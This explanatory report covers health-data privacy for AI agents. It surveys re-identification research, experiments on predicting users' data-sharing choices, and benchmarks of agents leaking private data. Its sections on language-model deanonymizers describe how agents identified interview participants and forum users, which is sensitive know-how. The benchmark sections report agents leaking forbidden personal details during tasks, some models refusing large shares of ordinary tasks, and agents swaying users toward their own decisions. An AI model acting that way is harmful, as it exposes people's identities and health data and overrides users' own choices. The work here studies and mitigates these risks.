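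The sleep study's data falls between these two kinds of evidence. Heart monitors in the review recorded the shape of each beat, often taking hundreds of readings a second, whereas a watch usually passes on a heart rate every few minutes and a summary of each night. Her data is therefore less revealing per hour, but it covers three years, and no study here tested a recording close to that long.

### Genomes and surnames

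Genetic data differs because relatives' data can identify a person. In 2013 Melissa Gymrek and colleagues inferred surnames for some of the men in public genome collections. A man usually gets both his Y chromosome and his surname from his father, and hobbyists post both on genealogy websites. The researchers estimated that searching these sites for Y-chromosome matches would recover the surnames of about 12 percent of white American men. They combined surnames with the ages and places of residence that the collections also published, and identified nearly 50 people, including relatives of the men they started with.

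Other ways of identifying a person from their genome have worked less well. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* tried to match genomes to photographs through traits visible in the face, and found that the average risk was low in practice. Even perfect knowledge of the traits would have produced relatively few correct matches.

The sleep study does not collect DNA. If a later request includes DNA, the user's agent should tell her that a cousin who uploads DNA to a genealogy site could make her family identifiable, whatever she does with her own data.

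### Attacks on properly de-identified data

In most of these experiments the researchers supplied the second dataset themselves. El Emam and colleagues looked instead for attacks that had re-identified people, and found 14 that researchers, journalists and others had reported by 2010. The attackers identified an average of 26 percent of the records across all the attacks, and 34 percent in those on health data. The health data average comes from so few attacks that the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0 to 74 percent.

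Twelve of the 14 datasets hadn't met any recognised standard of de-identification. The Massachusetts claims, which included full birth dates and postcodes, wouldn't have met one either. Only one attack was on health data that met the US standard, and the attackers correctly identified 2 of 15,000 records, or 0.013 percent.

This is the best evidence that careful de-identification works, but there isn't much of it, and El Emam and colleagues call it insufficient to draw conclusions. Failed attacks may go unpublished, and so may successful ones by people with something to hide. The reviewers also had an interest in the answer. In a *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) added a fact missing from the original disclosure, that El Emam was the founder of Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company. Anyone can check the review's published numbers, so this interest is only a reason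 for care.

The 0.013 percent figure is also of little use for judging the user's data. The standard's fixed list of identifiers would require removing the dates from a nightly sleep record, and those dates are much of what could match it to other data.

### Language models as investigators

Re-identification used to require a lot of patient work by a specialist. In 2026, several groups showed that ordinary AI models with web search can do much of that work, from free text as well as tables.

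In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which its AI had asked professionals how they use AI at work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a publication and traced six to specific published works. Some of these works had only one author, which identified the speaker. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

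Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had agreed to public release of the raw transcripts, and that the redaction was a courtesy, "not a privacy safeguard". Yet the script for the general-workforce interviews included an assurance that nothing participants shared would be "personally attributed" to them, which they could easily have taken as a promise of anonymity.

Lermen and colleagues later identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection, as far as they could check. They also tested their agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their forum profiles to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers knew these users' identities and removed the links for the test. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. Someone trying to stay anonymous would probably have revealed less.

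In the largest test so far, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. The best models named about 48 percent of these people. In the 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. The real interviews have no answer key, so some correct matches may be missing. The lower figure is still probably the better guide for an ordinary patient, because most people have a much smaller public record than someone who hosts a question-and-answer session on Reddit.

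Masking the names of people, places and organisations did little to prevent identification. In a sample of interviews that models had identified, at least one model still succeeded on 85 percent after the researchers masked these names. Wen and Li also found that, for six of the models, between 89 and 97 percent of the answers the model marked as high-confidence were correct. A person searching thousands of records could therefore discard most of the wrong answers by keeping only the high-confidence ones.

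Behavioural records show a similar pattern. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to re-identify people in film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Given rough dates and scores for two films, GPT-5 picked the right person out of 1,000 in 79 percent of cases, compared with 56 to 60 percent for a method that specialists designed in the 2000s. Language models add most when the clues are few or messy; with eight films, the older method was already right 98 percent of the time.

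Phone-use logs have more in common with another dataset in the study, the web searches that AOL released in 2006. From over a million long histories, Ko and colleagues chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. For ten of these, an agent found a name that the researchers could corroborate. Because they had picked promising cases, this doesn't mean that a quarter of people are identifiable from their searches.

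An agent can also identify someone when nobody intends it to. In a controlled test, Ko and colleagues gave agents a named dataset and an anonymous one, along with an ordinary analysis task and no mention of identities. Claude 4.5 linked the right person in 16 of 20 cases. An analyst at the drug company might therefore learn by accident who a participant is, and a contract that forbids attempts to re-identify people would not prevent it.

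### Clinical notes

Doctors' notes are the hardest part of a medical record to de-identify, because almost any sentence may contain a clue to the patient's identity. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, used the best of three tools to mask personal identifiers in notes about heart-failure patients in New York. Their model still matched 9 percent of the notes to the right patient in a hospital database of several thousand.

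Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, found a much lower figure in a much larger group, 170,283 patients at another New York hospital. They trained a small language model to guess facts such as sex, neighbourhood and type of insurance from de-identified notes, then calculated how far those guesses would narrow a list of all the patients. The chance of picking the right patient was at most 0.34 percent, or about 1 in 300, compared with 0.0091 percent when always guessing the most common answer for each fact.

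Both studies assume the attacker has the hospital's patient list, which would already be a serious breach. But Jiang and colleagues used a model with 110 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and gave it no social media data. They also found that a diagnosis alone helps to predict where in the city a patient lives, a clue that no tool can remove without also removing the medical information.

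*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) points out that a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date may together be enough to identify a child with cancer.

Re-identifying someone still requires outside information about them, but language models have made that information easy to search for. They also weaken earlier promises of anonymity, because models in 2030 may be able to identify people in a file that today's models cannot.

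### What protection costs a study

Secure environments aim to prevent re-identification by stopping records from being linked to other data. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text data for health research?* found no published method of re-identifying people where a data holder carefully prevents linking and restricts access to legitimate researchers. The environment also has to block the open web, and even then AI models can identify some people from memory. Three of the models that Wen and Li tested named 15 to 28 percent of their subjects without searching, though those subjects were unusually public.

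The environment is inconvenient for researchers, who have to use the tools it provides, get permission to bring in other data, and wait while someone checks their results. Without that check the protection can fail, as UK Biobank discovered. A small university team may also struggle to pay for such a system.

Aggregation means replacing precise values with broader ones, or individual records with group totals. It can remove very little that researchers need. Researchers studying sleep, for example, rarely need exact birthdays. If the dataset in the opening example gave only the year of birth, there would be about 5 million combinations (32,000 × 80 × 2), and each would fit about 64 Americans on average.

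In Na and colleagues' data, replacing 20-minute totals with daily ones cut matches on activity alone from 6 to 0.2 percent, but it would also erase when a person fell asleep or woke up, which research often needs. Daily totals gave little protection when demographics stayed in the file, as 87 percent of adults were still identifiable within the survey. Na and colleagues recommend combining the activity data of many people, which protects better but rules out any analysis that follows one person over time.

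*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that automatically removing identifiers from text can also change clinically relevant facts, so a study may end up with notes that are safer to share but inaccurate.

Differential privacy adds random noise to published results so that they hardly depend on any one person's data. Including or excluding a user's record can change the probability of any particular result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number that sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, the change is at most about 11 percent. To publish a count under this guarantee, a study would typically add noise that averages about 1 ÷ ε, or 10 people, in either direction.

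An error of 10 makes no difference to a count of 4,000 poor sleepers among 10,000 participants, but it makes a count of 12 people taking a rare drug worthless. Each further question also weakens the privacy guarantee, so researchers can't keep exploring the data indefinitely. These limits therefore mainly affect unplanned questions and research into rare conditions.

This protects the user against people who read the results, but not against the researchers who hold her file. Her phone could add the noise before sending anything, but hiding one person's readings takes so much noise that her three years of sleep data would be of little use on their own.

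### Which parts of the request carry the most risk

Since the university already knows who the user is, de-identification would protect her mainly from the drug company, later users of the data and anyone with a leaked copy. The table lists the riskiest items first, but this order is a judgement based on the evidence above, because no study has tested the combination of data in this request.

| Item | Who might link it to her | A safer version |
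|---|---|---|
| Birth date and postcode, if the study adds them | Anyone with a voter list or a marketing database | Year of birth and a large region |
| Phone-use logs | App companies, the phone's maker, people who know her habits | Minutes of use per hour, without app names |
| Medication list | Insurers, pharmacies, relatives | Types of drug, with rare ones left out |
| Heart rate and sleep | The watch's maker, an employer's fitness programme | Nightly summaries |

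The logs rank high on the list because they can contain many clues to a person's identity. An app for a small local church or a timetable app for one town greatly narrows down who the user could be. The risk rises steeply if the logs include locations. Lermen and colleagues cite research in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95 percent of people in a mobile-phone dataset.

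Most medication lists are less distinctive, since millions of people take the same few drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol. But knowing that someone takes a drug used by one person in 5,000 would narrow a study of 10,000 people to about two. The list is also the part that could hurt her most if someone found her record.

Exact dates make every other item riskier, because they let a stranger match the file to things he already knows. Suppose her sleep shifts by eight hours one Tuesday in March and returns to normal nine days later. Anyone who saw her holiday photographs could look for that pattern. The university could move all of her dates by the same random number of weeks, which would keep weekdays and the order of events but blur any effect of the season or of a particular public event.

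The agent should also send only the fields that its user has agreed to share. It should not add a covering note that explains why she sleeps badly, mentions her job and apologises for a gap in the data during her divorce, because language models can identify people from this kind of text.

### An honest statement of risk

Consent forms often stress that data will be de-identified, according to *Sharing digital health data responsibly*. An agent that only repeats this would tell its user little about her risk of re-identification. Quoting a percentage wouldn't help much either. Respectable studies give figures of 0.013 percent and 99.98 percent, and either would mislead her because neither describes the data she would share or the people who might want to trace it.

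Formal methods for grading re-identification risk don't yet cover every kind of health data. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* offers one based on past attacks, but its basic form covers only tables, not signals such as those from a heart monitor.

The agent can still tell her who could find her, what they would learn and what would make it less likely. For the sleep study, it might say something like this:

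"The university will remove your name before it passes your data on, but your record will probably still be unique. Someone who already has some of your sleep or phone data could use it to find the record, and would then see your medications too. I think that's unlikely if the data stays in a secure system, and more likely if the drug company gets its own copy. I can't give you a reliable percentage, because nobody has tested data like this. If the data leaks, we can't get it back, and it may become easier to trace as AI improves. Leaving out the phone logs they've asked for would probably reduce the risk most."

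## Experiments on how well AI predicts a user's data-sharing decisions

An agent that filters or answers data requests has to predict what its user would say, while one that only explains a study's risks can leave the decision to her. Several recent experiments have tested how well AI can make these predictions, all by roughly the same method. Researchers collect people's decisions about sharing data, have a language model guess them, and count the matches. The main scores vary from 40 to 87 percent, largely because the researchers asked different questions and gave the models different information. None of the experiments tested a real request from a medical study.

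### Guessing from a profile

The lowest score comes from a study that gave models only general information about each person. Flemings and Annavaram (2026, *PRIVACYSIM*) took 200 people from each of five earlier surveys, 1,000 in total, and had nine models predict each person's answers to between seven and ten questions about privacy and data sharing with chatbots or agents. The models received up to three kinds of information about each person: demographics, experience with AI, and general attitudes to privacy. They were not given any of the person's answers to the sharing questions.

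The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4 percent of the time when given information about the person and 36.3 percent of the time when given none. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone would have been right 48.8 percent of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers worked out the most common answers from the same people's responses. Still, it suggests that knowing what most people say helps prediction more than having this kind of information about one person.

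The models predicted least accurately on the health survey, in which Chinese adults rated how acceptable it would be for relatives, healthcare providers, government agencies or the AI company to see mental-health information from a chatbot consultation. Gemini matched 29.25 percent of their answers, while always predicting the most common answer would have matched 42.5 percent.

The survey closest to a research request, another of the five, asked US ChatGPT users how appropriate it would be to share their chat histories with various recipients, including university researchers. Gemini's predictions were within 15 points of users' answers on a 100-point scale 42 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the crude method. No one actually shared their history, though, and people can find a use of data appropriate without wanting to take part themselves.

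The models were worst at predicting the decisions of experienced AI users who said they weren't very worried about privacy. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models treat familiarity with AI as a sign of willingness to share. This is a problem for health agents, because people who connect their medical records to one are probably experienced users. Larger models and longer reasoning barely improved the predictions, so the stronger models released since the study may not do much better with the same information.

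### Guessing from a statement of preferences

A user can also tell the agent what she wants, for example in a standing instruction. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) had 307 smartphone users in the US and UK write a short privacy statement describing how they felt about sharing personal information. Half of them spent more than eight minutes on it. All the participants then decided whether well-known apps could use their location, camera, microphone, contacts, photos or calendar, making 14,682 decisions in total. GPT-4o decided on the same requests after reading each person's statement.

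The model's decisions matched people's 70.42 percent of the time with the statement and 66.49 percent without it. Refusing everything would have matched about 56 percent of the time. The statement added only about four points on average, but its effect varied widely between users. It raised agreement by 55 points for one person and lowered it by 33 for another. Agreement with individual users ranged from 22 to 100 percent.

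Groschupp and colleagues looked at the users at both extremes and found that statements worked well for people who had a firm rule and followed it, such as granting every permission an app requests. Some of the people whose scores fell had made choices that contradicted their statements. Longer statements helped slightly, and it made no clear difference whether people filled in a form or talked to a chatbot.

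Participants' answers in the study didn't always match their real decisions. Those with Android phones could report which permissions they had really granted, and in the study they chose to allow only 77 percent of these. A model that predicted every survey answer perfectly would therefore still get some real decisions wrong.

"I'm glad to help medical research, but not companies" is much shorter than most of these statements. It might work well if the user treats "not companies" as a firm rule, but her agent has no record of her applying that rule.

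### Guessing from past decisions

Models that were given people's earlier decisions score highest. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 US adults and asked them to imagine training a future personal assistant. For tasks such as planning a workout, participants said whether the assistant could share particular data with particular apps. They could answer "always share" or "never share", or say yes or no for now and have the assistant ask again next time.

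The model used each person's profile and earlier decisions, along with predictions based on people who had made similar choices. Overall, it was right 85.1 percent of the time. When it was confident, it was right 94.4 percent of the time, but it was confident on only 25.9 percent of the requests.

Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers. This excluded the cases in which people wanted to keep deciding for themselves, and more than half of the answers for data that a task needed were some form of "ask me next time". Of the 7,563 decisions that remained, 5,244 were to share, so an assistant that always shared would have scored 69 percent. The model scored 66.9 percent with no past decisions to go on and 77.7 percent with past decisions from one to four tasks.

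A long record of decisions is hard for a user to check. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes Narriva, a system that condenses the record into a few hundred words that the user could read and correct. One language model drafts a description of the user from her past answers, and another tries to reproduce those answers from the description. The system can use any mistakes to improve the next draft.

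On a UK survey about smart-home assistants, descriptions based on people's past sharing decisions predicted up to 87 percent of their other decisions, compared with 67 percent for descriptions based on their general attitudes. Narriva correctly predicted 41 of 58 people's answers (71 percent) about whether the assistant could share their sleeping hours with a health and fitness app. It correctly predicted 50 of 54 answers about sharing thermostat history with an entertainment app, but these were easy to guess because 47 of the 54 people found that sharing unacceptable.

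Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, use past decisions more strictly. Their system, ARIEL, asks whether an earlier decision logically settles the new one. If someone let a bank have her full Social Security number to open an account, for example, she would presumably let it have part of the number for the same purpose. It works like this:

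1. A language model ranks types of data by sensitivity, recipients by trust, and purposes by how relevant and well protected they are. It bases the rankings on the person's past decisions and fills gaps with general norms.
2. When a request arrives, ARIEL looks for past requests that differ from it in at most one feature, such as the recipient.
3. A past yes carries over if the new request ranks as no riskier. A past no carries over if the new request ranks as no safer.
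4. If past decisions point both ways, the majority wins. If there is no match or no majority, the user decides.

ARIEL had 60 past decisions from each person. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it decided 3,797 of 5,000 requests from the same smart-home survey and 1,681 of 3,020 from a survey about student records, and passed the rest to the user. Flemings and colleagues don't report plain accuracy, but their scores imply that about 92 percent of ARIEL's smart-home decisions and 86 percent of its student-record decisions were right. When the same model was just given the past decisions and had to answer every request, it was right about 88 percent of the time on the smart-home survey and 77 percent on the student-record survey.

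Some of the remaining errors came from people contradicting themselves. One person refused to share bank details with a finance app when the stated purpose was making transactions, but accepted the same request when it gave no purpose, which no method based on consistency could have predicted.

### Why the scores differ

| Experiment | What the model knew | Possible answers | Score | A simple rule would score |
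|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacySim | Profile and attitudes | Mostly four or five options | 40% | 49% (most common answer) |
| Groschupp and colleagues | Privacy statement | Allow or deny | 70% | 56% (always deny) |
| Wu and colleagues | Profile, past decisions, similar people's decisions | Always or never | 85% | 69% (always share) |
| Narriva, smart-home survey | Past decisions | Acceptable or not | 87% | About 65% (always refuse) |

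(The last figure in the table comes from ARIEL's sample of the same survey.)

Part of the gap comes from the number of possible answers. PrivacySim reuses participants' answers from Wu and colleagues' study, and Gemini scored 42.7 percent on those questions, half of what that study reported. But PrivacySim kept all four options and showed the model no past decisions. In PrivacySim, a guess of "somewhat acceptable" also counts as wrong when the person said "completely acceptable". When Flemings and Annavaram counted guesses one step away on the five-point scales as correct, Gemini's average rose to 63 percent, and information about the person no longer made any real difference.

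Past decisions usually predict new ones better than attitudes do, as the Narriva results show, but a handful may not be enough. When Groschupp and colleagues gave their model eight of each person's decisions, agreement fell by about a point and the model became more cautious.

Models also do better on familiar requests. People in the smart-home survey answered well over a hundred questions in the same format, so almost any new question resembled an old one. The ordinary method was also right about 92 percent of the time on requests that ARIEL could settle from a past decision, but only about 75 percent of the time on those that ARIEL passed to the user.

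Most research requests will be unfamiliar in this sense. A user might get a few a year, and each may differ from the last in its data, recipients and purpose at once. An agent could draw on her app permissions instead, but people's limits on sharing vary a lot from one context to another. The 85 and 87 percent scores are therefore probably too high for a request like the sleep study's. The 71 percent for sleeping hours may be closer, but even that prediction had many similar questions to draw on.

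### When people come round to their agent's answer

When a model's decision differs from the user's, the model isn't always wrong. Groschupp and colleagues showed people some of the decisions the model had made for them, with its reasons. In 611 cases, the model's decision differed from the person's own. People then preferred the model's decision 49 percent of the time and their own 42 percent of the time, and were unsure about the rest. They preferred the model's decision about 60 percent of the time when it was stricter than theirs, but only 27 percent of the time when it was more permissive.

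Groschupp and colleagues say they can't tell whether people changed their minds because they noticed something they had missed or because the model persuaded them. They also give an adjusted score that counts these changes in the model's favour, which raises agreement from 71 to 87 percent for requests without a described situation. This adjustment is fair only if people would have reached the same view without reading the model's argument.

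Helping to build an agent may make people trust it more than they should. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK on agents that would represent them in questions about household energy. Participants corrected a description of themselves, tried the agent on a few scenarios, and revised the description where the agent's answers were clearly off. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

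On new scenarios, the agents ranged from always matching their person's answer to hardly ever matching it. They never gave neutral answers, though people sometimes did, and their answers were more alike than people's were. In a scenario about slowing down electric-car charging, whenever a person and an agent took opposite sides, the agent was the one that approved. A user who sees only her own agent can't notice that thousands of others lean the same way. If agents leaned toward accepting studies, each user might dismiss an odd answer as chance while researchers received a lot of data that people hadn't wanted to share.

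Fell suggests several reasons for the misplaced trust: people could revise the agent until the tests went well, as they mostly did; general statements about someone's values tend to feel personal; and people like things they helped to make. The study is tiny, and few people have settled views on its subject, so some participants may have changed their minds between the two rounds. It still shows that users' satisfaction with an agent is a poor measure of how faithfully it represents them.

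An agent can learn a user's objection correctly and then apply it too widely. One participant had opposed a special energy tariff for people who struggle with their bills, so the agent opposed a later proposal that included one, but the participant was neutral about that proposal. An agent could make the same mistake with an objection to data sharing such as "not companies".

A user who reviews her agent's past decisions with it should therefore give her own answers before she sees the agent's. The agent could withhold its answers until then.

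### Human and AI stand-ins for patients

Relatives and other surrogates who decide for patients also have to guess what someone else would want. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which surrogates misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

Sim and colleagues built an AI stand-in using GPT-4o and tested it with 15 adults. Participants said what mattered to them in life and care, and how much pain or expense they would accept to live longer. They then decided whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped in each of five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. After each decision, they saw the AI's recommendation and its reasons, and could correct it before the next one.

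Participants accepted 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 87 percent. In nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite, so the AI had matched only 56 of their 75 original choices, or 75 percent. The better measure of accuracy depends again on whether the AI helped people think or swayed them.

Even the lower figure is above the two-thirds implied for human surrogates, but it doesn't show that the AI is better, because no relatives judged these five situations and the AI had each person's stated goals. A fair test would give a relative and an AI the same cases and withhold both answers from the patient until she had decided.

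There is also less reason to accept such errors in research. A surrogate who is wrong a third of the time may still be the best option for an unconscious patient, because the patient cannot answer. An agent can nearly always ask its user about a study, and researchers can usually wait a few days for the answer.

### What the error rates mean for shared data

A user has more reason to care about precision than accuracy. Precision is the proportion of an agent's shares that she wanted. Wu and colleagues' model had a precision of 92.8 percent when it decided every request, so 72 of every 1,000 shares were unwanted. If each share carries that risk independently, the chance that ten shares include at least one unwanted one is

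1 − 0.928^10 ≈ 0.53

or about 53 percent.

The model's errors cluster among certain users. It made no unwanted shares for 37 percent of people, so it must have made more than its average for some of the others. This clustering makes a randomly chosen user less likely to have an unwanted share among her ten, but users who have one are more likely to have several. The average is still 0.72 unwanted shares per ten.

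Precision also falls when people are less willing to share. The model shared 85.2 percent of what people wanted to share and 15.2 percent of what they didn't. Of the Californian patients described earlier, 43 percent shared their vital signs with companies, so out of 1,000 requests from companies, patients would accept 430 and refuse 570. If the model kept the same rates with these patients, it would make about 366 wanted shares (430 × 0.852) and 87 unwanted ones (570 × 0.152). Unwanted shares would be 19 percent of the total, and ten independent shares would include at least one unwanted share about 88 percent of the time.

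An agent's developer could therefore report high precision based entirely on easy requests. To show how precise the agent is on research requests, the developer would have to test it on those requests and report results for companies and universities separately.

### When to share and when to ask

How sure an agent should be before it shares depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the user would agree, B the benefit of a share she wants, and L the loss from one she doesn't. B includes anything she values, such as helping future patients. If refusing counts as zero, sharing is worth on average

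pB − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when pB is greater than L − pL, which rearranges to

p > L / (B + L)

If an unwanted share is as bad as a wanted one is good, the agent should share whenever the user is more likely than not to agree. If it is nine times as bad, the agent needs to be more than 90 percent sure, and if it is 99 times as bad, more than 99 percent. Since a prediction isn't consent, this rule applies only once the user has told the agent to act on its best guess.

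At 92.8 percent precision, the model made about 13 wanted shares for every unwanted one. By the same calculation, its sharing does more good than harm on average only if an unwanted share is less than about 13 times as bad as a wanted one is good. At the precision calculated for company requests, the limit is about four times. Nobody appears to have measured B or L for a research request. L is probably much higher for phone-use logs than for nightly sleep summaries, so a single threshold for the whole request would be a mistake.

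The agent also needs a reliable value for p. In Groschupp and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was generally more confident in decisions that more people had made. GPT-4.1's confidence averaged 97 percent and showed no such pattern. An agent that relied on GPT-4.1's figures for p would share data far too readily.

The agent can also defer to the user by asking her, which takes some of her time and attention, C. If she answers as she wishes, asking is worth pB − C, because she accepts the requests she wants and turns down the rest. Asking is better than refusing when p is above C/B, and better than sharing when p is below 1 − C/L. Suppose B is 10, L is 90 and C is 1. The agent should then refuse if p is under 10 percent, share if it is over about 99 percent, and ask in between. If C rises to 8, the range for asking shrinks to between 80 and 91 percent, and if C reaches 9, the range disappears. An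 agent should therefore ask about almost everything when requests are rare, and less often when the user is tired of questions.

The experiments show this trade-off in practice. The table gives approximate results per 100 requests, assuming that people answer correctly when asked. The rows involve different people and requests, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Decided by the AI | Wrong decisions | Questions for the user |
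|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, deciding everything | 100 | 15 | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues, only when confident | 26 | 1 or 2 | 74 |
| Groschupp and colleagues, strict about sharing | 64 | 19 | 36 |
| ARIEL, smart-home survey | 76 | 6 | 24 |
| ARIEL, student records | 56 | 8 | 44 |

In Wu and colleagues' results, asking the user 74 questions prevents about 13 or 14 errors, or one for every five or six interruptions. Groschupp and colleagues required complete confidence before the AI allowed access but only 50 percent before it denied access. With these thresholds, the AI shared nothing against the person's wishes, but it refused access the person would have allowed in 19 cases, nearly a third of its decisions. The researchers measured this on data they already had, so the AI might still make unwanted shares for new users.

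A language model can't be relied on to identify when it should ask the user. GPT-5 was allowed to answer that it couldn't tell, but did so for only 79 of the 5,000 smart-home requests, whereas ARIEL's rules, used with the same model, left 1,190 undecided. A developer would do better to build in fixed triggers for asking, such as a new type of recipient, than to depend on the model to flag uncertain cases. None of these experiments tested attempts to manipulate the AI, so an agent that answers messages from strangers may do worse.

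For the sleep study, the user's remark could support almost any p between 20 and 80 percent. With the first set of values above, that is well within the range where the agent should ask. The agent could still use its prediction to order the requests it shows her. If ten are waiting, it could put the ones she is likely to accept at the top and keep the rest further down the list, where she can still find them.

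## Tests of whether agents keep to a user's limits when data is requested

An agent may correctly identify what its user would refuse to share and still share it. It might attach a whole file when the user agreed to share one column, or mention her medication in an email about something else. Researchers test for this by giving agents invented personal data and a task, then counting the details they leak. Most of the tasks are everyday ones, such as writing to a manager, rather than requests from medical studies.

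### How a test decides what counts as a leak

Most of these tests build on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) uses a formal version with five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions on passing it on. In the sleep study, the agent would send the user's heart-rate data to the university on condition that only one project uses it. Sending the same data to her employer would break a norm.

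In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) turned the theory into 117 scored cases. Each case has a task, a recipient, a list of items the agent must share and a list of items it must not share. In one case, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supply items from a shopping list that also contains personal items. The agent leaks if its message includes anything from the forbidden list.

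An agent that refuses every task never leaks, so Goel and Gurevych also calculate the leak rate among the cases an agent attempted. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8 percent of all cases and refused 41.9 percent, so it leaked in about 32 percent of the cases it attempted (0.188 ÷ (1 − 0.419)).

Researchers chose the list items for two of the tests below by having a language model judge each item from the points of view of someone strict about privacy, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned. They kept only the items on which all three agreed. This avoids disputes over scoring, but it also removes the cases on which reasonable people differ, and research requests are often such cases. The tests mostly measure common norms rather than one person's limits, so an agent could get a perfect score and still send a user's data to a drug company after the user said "not companies".

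### Leaks during ordinary tasks

PrivacyLens (2024) was an early test of agents. According to *MedPriv-Bench* (2026), PrivacyLens showed that models can answer questions about privacy correctly and still leak private information when they carry out a user's instructions.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks on copies of a forum, a shop and a site for programmers. In one task, a couple's chat about buying a television also mentioned prescriptions, and the agent had to add the television to a wish list without revealing the prescriptions. Agents built on models from 2024 leaked private information in 10 to 46 percent of tasks, mainly when they wrote long texts. In 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, at least one agent leaked, compared with only one of the 26 wish-list tasks. It is therefore probably safer for an agent to fill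 in a study's form than to write the researchers a letter.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also argue that asking a model what it should share makes it look safer than it is. Their published comparison seems to contain a mistake, since the privacy scores it lists for the agents are identical to the agents' task-completion scores in the main results. Using the privacy scores from the main results instead, GPT-4o still looked safer when asked (92 percent) than when acting as an agent (64 percent), as did GPT-4o mini. The two scores were about the same for GPT-4 Turbo, and both Llama models looked less safe when asked than when acting as agents.

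An agent that remembers its user leaks more of the user's data as it does more tasks. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) had models write to landlords, doctors and others on behalf of ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts about each. GPT-5 had improperly revealed 0.1 percent of the facts after one task and 9.6 percent after 40. When it repeated every task five times, the figure reached 25.1 percent.

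The measure counts a fact as leaked if it is disclosed even once, so small risks accumulate over repeated tasks, as they do with unwanted shares. This makes the measure suitable for testing an agent that will answer requests for years.

GPT-5 was better at choosing the right topic than the right details. It gave a financial aid office 82 percent of the financial facts the office needed and 14 percent of those the office did not need. An agent with this fault might correctly see that a study needs sleep data, then add the user's notes on why she sleeps badly. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) did not use the dataset for its main experiments because many labels are missing and some of the facts make sense only together.

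*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest of the newer tests, with 936 tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and WhatsApp. The table gives examples from all four tests.

| Test | Agent | Leaked | Cost or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | GPT-4o | 36.2% of tasks | Didn't complete 54.5% of tasks |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | GPT-5 | 25.1% of facts, over five runs | Left out 43.4% of necessary facts |
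| Goel and Gurevych | Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% of cases | Refused 1.7% |
| Goel and Gurevych | GPT-5.4 | 18.8% of cases | Refused 41.9% |
| Goel and Gurevych | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.3% of cases | Refused none |
| Guo and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code | 32.5% of tasks | Failed 2.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, in OpenClaw | 36.9% of tasks | Failed 4.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash, in Google ADK | 94.4% of tasks | Failed 1.0% |

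These rates are much higher than a user should expect from day to day, because Goel and Gurevych searched for cases that tended to make other models leak, and the AgentCIScope team kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The differences between agents are more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it should have in 97 percent of cases, so a user who judged it by its finished work would have had no warning of leaks. An agent can also leak data without finishing its task, as in one of Goel and Gurevych's runs, where an agent leaked medical information while failing to complete a calendar action.

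### What caution costs

Warning an agent about irrelevant data usually reduces leaks but makes the agent somewhat less helpful. When Zharmagambetov and colleagues gave GPT-4o a warning with worked examples, the share of tasks in which it leaked data fell from 36 to 9 percent, and the share it completed fell from 46 to 42 percent. In *HEAMS* (2026), one memory system leaked 35 percent of forbidden items without a rule to recall only what a task needed, and 17 percent with it. The rule also reduced helpful answers from 75 to 70 percent. With no memory at all, leaks fell to 1 percent, but only 34 percent of answers were helpful.

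Goel and Gurevych got better results by telling agents to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate to share with that recipient, before writing anything. Among attempted cases, average leaks fell from 52 to 16 percent, while the share of cases in which the agent included everything necessary rose from 63 to 86 percent. They tried this on only three models. When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave models instructions about privacy, the models shared everything or nothing. Those models were older, and a general instruction to protect privacy gives an agent less guidance than a named recipient does.

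Training may also reduce leaks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model leaked about 26 percent of the facts in the CIMemories test over 48 tasks, and special training kept this below 5 percent.

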